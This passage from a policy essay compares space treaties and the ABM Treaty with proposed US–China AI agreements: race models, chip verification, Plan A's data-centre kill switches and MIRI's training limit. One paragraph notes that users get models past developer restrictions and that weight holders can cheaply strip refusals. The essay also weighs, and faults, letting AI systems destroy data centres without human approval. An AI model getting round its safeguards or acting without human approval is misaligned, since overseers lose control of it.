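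Far more countries have signed the Accords than have joined the Moon Agreement, but the Accords require much less, since no one has to share any income. China and Russia have not signed and are planning a lunar base together. As with Intelsat, the United States and its partners have written rules for a new activity while the main rival stays outside.

### Weapons and lunar sites up to 2026

The powers became less restrained as satellites became more useful in war. The Soviet Union resumed testing anti-satellite weapons in 1975. President Carter opened talks on limiting such weapons in 1978, but the talks failed. Buono explains that many other weapons could also destroy satellites, which made a limit hard to define, and that American officials didn't want to negotiate while they were behind. China destroyed one of its own satellites in 2007 and Russia did the same in 2021, and the wreckage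 endangered other spacecraft. In May 2025 Trump announced Golden Dome, a missile defence that would include interceptors in orbit. The 1967 treaty permits all of this as long as the weapons are not nuclear.

The treaty faced a more direct challenge in 2024, when the American government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Stationing one in orbit would violate the treaty. Putin denied the claim, but that April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban. Russia has more reason to want such a weapon than either superpower had in 1967. The United States and its allies now rely heavily on satellites, most of which are commercial and fly in low orbits with little protection from radiation. Porteous cites a Defense Department study which found that one small nuclear explosion could disable all the unprotected ones within weeks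 or months.

Porteous argues that inspection has become technically possible, because spacecraft can now approach and examine satellites. An inspecting craft would probably have to come very close, though, since radiation from a warhead weakens quickly with distance. Governments would also have to let foreign spacecraft approach their most secret satellites, which neither superpower was willing to accept in the 1960s.

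On the Moon, the dispute is about who will get to the best places first. Spacecraft have found signs of water ice near the south pole, where there are few good landing sites. Crews could drink the water or turn it into rocket fuel. Bill Nelson, then head of NASA, warned in January 2023 that China might occupy a site under the guise of research and tell others to keep out. Ye Peijian, who directed China's lunar programme, had expressed the same fear about other countries. A safety zone could prevent accidents, but a large or permanent one around a rare ice deposit would be hard to distinguish from a territorial claim.

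### Good timing or small stakes

No country has claimed the Moon, and nobody has shown that any country has put a nuclear weapon in orbit. One explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union promised early not to do these things, before either had an advantage to protect, and later felt bound by their promise. The other is that they gave up only things they didn't want to do anyway.

| Rule | Known leader at the time? | What a country could gain by breaking or refusing it | Result |
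|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons in orbit, 1963 and 1967 | No | Little that missiles didn't already provide | No confirmed violation, but suspicion of Russia since 2024 |
| No national claims, 1967 | No | Little until recently | No claims |
| Limits on anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | The Soviet Union, in tested weapons | A great deal in a war | No agreement |
| Shared gains from mining, 1979 | The spacefaring countries as a group | Possibly a great deal, but decades later | The main space powers refused to join |

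These results fit the second explanation better. The rules that held required the powers to give up little. Signing the Moon Agreement would have required them to give up nothing for decades, yet the main space powers still refused. They were evidently looking far enough ahead to consider what a promise would later require of them, so they had probably judged that the 1967 treaty would require little. The 1963 test ban is also evidence against the importance of timing, because both superpowers had already tested nuclear weapons in space when they agreed to stop.

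The best evidence that timing mattered is how the United States behaved after it won the race. From 1969 to 1972 it landed twelve people on the Moon, and no other country could send anyone. Congress insisted that the astronauts plant only the American flag, but also declared that this was not a claim to territory. Without the treaty, a claim would have been easy and popular, and the Soviet Union would probably have felt obliged to dispute it, so the treaty may well have prevented a pointless quarrel. But the United States had no practical use for lunar territory, so its restraint shows only that an early rule can hold when the leader has little to gain by breaking it.

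The treaty's age is weaker evidence that governments feel bound by it than it seems, because the treaty may merely describe what they wanted anyway. Suppose a rule that governments feel bound by would survive a serious temptation to break it nine times in ten, and a rule that merely described what they wanted would survive three times in ten. If the treaty survived one such temptation, someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now consider the first three times as likely as the second. Sixty years without a serious temptation shouldn't change that person's mind at all, because the treaty would be intact under either explanation.

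The case for early rules would be stronger if archives showed that a government had wanted to put a nuclear weapon in orbit and gave up the idea because of the treaty. The Soviet missile tests are the nearest known case, but the 1991 report suggests otherwise. Russia's present choice is a much harder test. If Russia has a workable weapon and keeps it on the ground for fear of breaking the treaty, then the treaty will have restrained a country that had something to gain. If Russia is only reluctant to destroy its own satellites, or China's, its restraint won't show that the treaty worked. The first dispute over a valuable ice deposit will also test whether the country that arrives first lets its rival work nearby.

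## Would the rules hold once one side had pulled ahead?

The Outer Space Treaty has lasted partly because neither superpower had much to gain by breaking it. An AI treaty would be much harder to sustain, because a country that gained a decisive strategic advantage could break its promises and nobody could punish it. Moorhouse's insurance would be worthless if the winner refused to honour it. This commitment problem can cause preventive wars, and it is also the main obstacle to any rules meant to prevent them.

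### Promises from a country that nobody can punish

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. They think two problems stand in the way.

Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem", in which a penalty that would deter the United States today may no longer deter it once it has pulled ahead. Forfeiting a trillion dollars for breaking its word would take about 3 per cent of its annual output now, but only about 0.03 per cent if AI made its economy a hundred times larger. A bad reputation would also matter less, because other states punish a promise-breaker by refusing to deal with it later, and a dominant state might not need them. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the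 United States gained from it.

The rules might also fail to hold because of the type shift problem. A different government may be in power when a promise has to be kept, and even the same leaders may change their aims once they have the power to dominate. Nobody in office has ever held a decisive strategic advantage, so a rival can learn little from their records about how they would use one.

### Attaching a cost to a promise

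A government can make a promise more believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four ways of doing this, according to when the government incurs the cost and whether its later behaviour changes the amount.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Effect once it is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | Works if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the promise |
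| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI models follow rules | None |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A commitment to keep funding that work | None |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Assets deposited with a third party | Works if the deposit is worth more than the gain |

Sunk costs can't show a rival that a government is restrained, because an aggressive government would be willing to spend more. Suppose a rival can't tell which kind of government the United States has. Either kind would lose 30 in a preventive attack, and dominance would be worth 1,000 to the aggressive kind. A restrained government would spend up to 30 to persuade the rival not to attack. An aggressive one would spend up to 1,030, because it would also be protecting its chance of dominance. It can match anything the restrained government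 is willing to spend, so the rival learns nothing from the spending.

Tying hands can work because it changes what the aggressive government wants to do. A penalty of 50 would not stop it from taking 1,000, but a penalty of 1,000 would. The rival would then no longer need to know which kind of government it faced. But it is hard to find a penalty that would hurt a dominant country that much.

A deposit might come closer to holding the leader to the rules. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could destroy them. Because the United States could use the chips the whole time, it wouldn't need to set a date for their return, after which it could attack without losing them. To escape the penalty, it would have to seize the chips and defeat its rival at the same time. But a country that could quickly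 build many more chips might accept the loss. Patell and Guest even suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

### Removing the option to attack

A government could instead try to make an attack impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. The United States might build AI systems that lack the ability to overpower another country, or that refuse to help anyone do so. It might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or that switch themselves off when they enter another country's airspace. A rival that was sure of these limits would not have to trust anyone's present or future intentions.

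Nobody knows how to build limits on use into AI or weapons reliably. Users often get AI models to do things that the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals for little money. A rival would have to check every system it knew about and make sure there were no others. An AI that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries that led to them, or help to build a successor without the restriction. The owner of a weapon that fires only after an attack could fake an attack to unlock it. A weapon's sensors can determine its location more easily than who started a war, so geographical limits are probably the most practical of these ideas.

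Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept the more drastic measures today, but they also describe more ordinary ones. AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike, and could get more access to the most secret weapons programmes. None of these would bind a determined president, but several together might make a rival somewhat less afraid.

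### Why promises work better when rivals are unsure

Making a rival somewhat less afraid may be enough to stop it from attacking first. Suppose a country would lose 100 if the United States overpowered it and 30 if it attacked first. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it is at least 70 per cent confident that the Americans won't use that advantage against it. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance of their gaining the advantage, 25 per cent confidence is enough. Patell and Guest find restraint much more feasible when rivals doubt that the advantage will materialise, which they also consider more realistic. A rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only while it is behind.

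This supports making promises early, but on the same numbers such promises could later fail. A country that was 50 per cent confident in American restraint would feel safe enough while it doubted that a decisive advantage was coming. If it then became certain that one was coming, and was still only 50 per cent confident in American restraint, it would have reason to attack. An early agreement would therefore need guarantees that grew stronger as the technology advanced.

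### A model of two countries racing

The rival's restraint matters as well, because both countries have to decide how fast to go. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this decision. Each of two countries chooses a normal pace or a faster, riskier one. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets B from adopting it later. If either goes faster, both lose c, which stands for the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower one's chance of being first falls to x.

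A country that speeds up alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and pays c. Take A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2. The gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24, and each country's expected payoffs depend on c as follows:

| What the two countries do | Payoff if c = 10 | Payoff if c = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| This country speeds up alone | 74 | 54 |
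| Both speed up | 50 | 30 |
| This country holds back alone | 26 | 6 |

When the added danger is 10, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the danger is 30, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, so an agreement can be stable. But holding back alone is so bad that a country should hold back only if it is at least 80 per cent confident that the other will too. This threshold is the gain divided by the danger, 24/30. Good verification could provide that confidence, but it couldn't make an agreement stable when the danger is only 10, because each country would want to cheat even if it was sure that the other was complying.

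The repeated version gives more reason for hope. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, a country that sees its rival speed up can respond by speeding up permanently. Suppose each round lasts a year, and ordinary AI progress in that year is worth 5 to each country if both hold back, 3 if both race, and 8 to a country that races alone. With c at 10, holding back is now stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one year is below about 41 per cent. The threat of retaliation works because there will probably be a next year, so it is weakest just before AGI arrives, when each country most needs it.

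Once AGI arrives, the game ends and the loser can't punish the winner. But an agreement to share could still change the earlier rounds. Suppose the winner will hand over 25, making the payoffs 75 and 45. Speeding up alone then gains only 0.3 × 30 = 9, less than the danger of 10, so even in a single round neither country wants to race if the other holds back. If both countries think there is only a 50% chance that the winner will keep its promise, though, promising an equal split isn't enough. The expected payoffs are then 80 and 40, and speeding up alone gains 12, which is more than the danger. So doubt about whether the winner will share is also a cause of the race.

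Abraham and colleagues assume that the two governments see the same risks and rewards, and that the danger is the same whether one or both speed up. They also note that a follower might benefit from the first country's work. If being second were nearly as good as being first, there would be little reason to race.

### Checking what chips are doing

Every serious plan for enforcing an agreement depends on each country knowing what the other's AI chips are doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could monitor AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special-purpose devices there and build a facility, trusted by all sides, that could analyse the evidence without revealing commercial or military secrets.

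*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work. Devices on the network cables record what goes in and out of the chips, in a form the owner can't alter later. Inspectors pick some of these records at random, and a computer with no outside connection repeats the calculations. If the owner said the chips were running an approved model when they were actually training a new one, the results won't match. If 1 per cent of the work is secret and inspectors repeat 500 randomly chosen pieces, they have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing it.

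The equipment is at an early stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that a hardware firm built on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The firm would presumably benefit from wider use. Chips could also be designed to block forbidden work, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology may take several years to develop. In either case, devices in declared data centres can't detect undeclared chips. To find those, governments would need sales records, data on power use, spies and whistleblowers.

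### Small punishments for small breaches

Forethought suggests that two powers could agree to grow in step, keeping roughly the balance they started with. If one grew too fast or grabbed too much, the other would retaliate in proportion. This would keep either from becoming dominant, so neither would have to trust a dominant rival. The arrangement works only if each side can see what the other has, no single breach can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation.

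The second condition depends mainly on how fast a cheater can advance. Suppose both countries' capability doubles every year under the agreement, and one cheats for three months before the other notices. If the cheater's capability doubles every six months, it gains a lead of 19 per cent, and the other can respond by speeding up for a while. If it doubles every month, the cheater ends up nearly seven times as capable as the other, and a small punishment would come too late. Forethought accepts that such a balance could be too fragile.

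### Data centres that a rival can disable

Plan A tries to deal with this by giving the United States and China each a way to shut down the other's data centres. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a long scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in July 2026 as a recommendation. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, summarises how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace about 98.5 per cent of the existing ones. They move these to data centres that the other side can inspect. Companies keep training models there, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI is about as able as the best human experts, and use it to work on safety.

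Research on new methods would be public, so a company or country could not build a lead on a secret discovery. But publishing it would also help secret projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, estimates that such projects could use about 38 per cent of the progress, compared with 7 per cent if researchers worked in strict isolation.

*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, presents a way to make progress reversible. New American data centres would be in Mongolia, next to China, and new Chinese ones would be in Canada. Their chips would stop working unless they kept receiving coded messages from the rival country. If one side broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the data centres. If one side tried to seize its data centres back, they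 would also be destroyed, preferably by explosives already on the site, to avoid firing a missile. Both countries would then fall back on older chips in storage, divided roughly as they were before the deal.

The deal's main weakness is that the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares them to dry wood piling up near a fire. The world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal could take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about fourteen hours if it collapsed in 2040. Each country would have very little time to notice that the other was cheating.

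The side that was cheated might also decide not to retaliate. Suppose the United States cheated in 2040. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would lose its own. China's computing power would fall from about half of the American total to about a tenth, because the stored chips reflect the earlier American lead. A Chinese leader who expected a race would have good reason to leave the American data centres alone. The fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would then discourage the punishment on which the plan depends. Forethought suggests letting very reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval, but a false alarm could then ruin much of the world economy.

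The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran dealt with hesitation less drastically. Any one participant could start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member's veto could therefore help restore the sanctions but could not block them. This reversed the arrangement Baruch had feared in 1946, in which a veto could protect a violator. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. But restoring sanctions on Iran demanded little of those three countries, whereas Plan A would require a country to sacrifice its own data centres.

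*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no real procedures for making decisions. That could matter a great deal if the evidence of cheating were unclear. The plan's supporters don't expect it to be permanent. The same co-author cites a colleague's estimate that a slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within ten years, which is about 7 per cent a year if the risk is constant. The co-author also estimates that there is about a 20 per cent chance that a secret project overtakes the deal or is on course to.

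Forethought would start by fixing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. The drawback is that companies would go without the extra chips that allow them to use safer but less efficient kinds of AI. But if the limit proved to be a mistake, governments could add chips later much more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them.

### A limit on training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposes halting AI development well short of superintelligence, potentially for decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller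 training runs would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, at about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

The coalition would find existing chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. It would ban research that advanced progress towards superintelligence or made the treaty harder to enforce, and use interviews and whistleblowers to find violations. It would respond to breaches with sanctions and visa bans and, if necessary, by disrupting the offending project.

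Under this approach, nobody would have to trust a dominant country, because no country would develop the technology that might make it dominant. There is also less reason to fear a sudden collapse than under Plan A, since companies would not be building ever larger stocks of chips for forbidden work. But a breach would be easy to hide, because 10^24 operations require few chips. A thousand Nvidia H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could perform that many in about a month. One such breach would not be a disaster, since models trained with that much computation already exist.

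Better methods are a bigger problem. If software improvements kept doubling the effect of computing power every six months, as in the estimate Sytsma cites, a model at the limit in five years would match one that needs a thousand times as much computing today. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but a few people with a new idea would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre. Scher and colleagues say that advances in capabilities or methods could weaken the agreement, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

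| Design | How a country detects a breach | What happens next | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | It watches the other side's resources and capabilities | It retaliates in proportion | One breach may be decisive |
| Chips that limit their own use | The chip recognises forbidden work | The chip stops | Someone may alter the chip or use others |
| Plan A | Inspectors and devices in shared data centres | The rival stops the chips and destroys the data centres | The rival may be too slow or unwilling |
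| MIRI's draft | Chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Better methods may need few chips |

All four work by preventing a decisive lead, and none gives a country that already has one much reason to keep its word. If one country gains such a lead anyway, the other can rely only on the commitments the leader chooses to honour.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002

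The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit a technology that could have let one of them escape the other's retaliation. In May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned national defences against long-range missiles. Each country could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and in 1974 they reduced this to one.

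Suppose a country with such defences struck first and destroyed all but 100 of its enemy's warheads. With 1,000 interceptors, each with a 50% chance of success, it could fire ten at each remaining warhead and have about a 90% chance of stopping them all. With only 100, it could fire one at each, and about 50 warheads would get through. The treaty therefore helped to preserve mutual assured destruction.

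Violations were fairly easy to detect. Each country used its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were doing. A joint commission discussed complaints. The treaty also restricted the large radars that a national defence would need. These took years to build and were visible from space, so a country that decided to break out of the treaty would give its rival plenty of warning.

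The other SALT agreement shows how a lead can grow outside the rules. It froze missile launchers for five years but didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States was already deploying missiles with several warheads and the Soviet Union was not, so American negotiators were reluctant to give up that advantage. Soviet engineers caught up within a few years, and both arsenals grew enormously.

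The ABM Treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation. His government agreed to dismantle the radar, which had never become operational.

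The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also survived an American attempt to loosen it. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences that used new technologies. Senators who remembered what the Nixon administration had told them in 1972 objected, and Congress refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional interpretation. So domestic politics can sometimes hold a government to a promise to an adversary, despite the doubts that Patell and Guest raise. But the Soviet Union was still a superpower, and many of those senators thought the treaty protected the United States too.

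The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty faced a harder test after the Soviet Union collapsed. By 2001 the Russian economy was about 3 per cent the size of the American economy at market exchange rates. President Clinton had kept the treaty while trying to negotiate changes, and in September 2000 he left the decision on a national missile defence to his successor. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. He gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002.

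Both problems that Patell and Guest describe arose here. The United States had become much stronger than its rival, and a new president had different aims. Russia could do little in response. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it didn't threaten Russian security, and Russia announced it would no longer observe START II, an arms treaty that had never come into force. The two countries had signed another agreement to reduce their arsenals three weeks before the ABM Treaty ended.

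The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by a decade, but that is weak evidence that the promise restrained the Americans, because their interceptors had done badly in tests and they had little to deploy. After the United States withdrew in 2002, Russia remained safe mainly because it kept thousands of warheads, while the United States had only 44 long-range interceptors by the end of 2017. The withdrawal still added to the arms race, at least by Putin's account. When he presented a set of new nuclear weapons in 2018, including the Poseidon torpedo, he said they were a response to it.

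A country that expects to fall behind in AI should therefore want protection that would outlast the agreement, as Russia's warheads did. It should also be wary of copying the six-month notice period, which was short compared with the years needed to build a missile defence but could be long enough for a leader in AI to pull far ahead.

### What would show that a promise can outlast a lead

Historians could look more closely at why the United States didn't build a national missile defence in the 1990s. If Clinton's advisers believed that one would work, but rejected it because the United States had promised Russia not to build one, that would be evidence of a leading country keeping a promise it would have gained by breaking, to a rival that could no longer punish it. The case would show little if they waited only because the interceptors kept missing. The best cases would be those where the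 leading country had a lot to gain, the follower had lost its leverage, and the promise survived at least one change of government.

For AI, the two countries could run exercises before they relied on any of these designs. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a monitored data centre, and another would try to find it, get a decision from political leaders and shut the chips down. If this took six days, it would be fast enough to stop a cheater that needed two weeks to pull decisively ahead, but not one that needed only fourteen hours. Before they allow the stock of chips to grow, governments should find out roughly how long a cheater would need.

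The United States and China could also try out a real hostage arrangement, in which each holds a switch for one of the other's large data centres. The first months would prove little, since neither side would be giving up much. We would learn far more if one country then moved clearly ahead, elected or appointed new leaders, and still left the switch in its rival's hands without quietly moving its most important work elsewhere.

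The follower's behaviour would also be evidence. Leaders can say they trust a guarantee while preparing for it to fail. But if China began to fall behind and still cut back its preparations to sabotage American data centres, that would show it expected the guarantee to hold.
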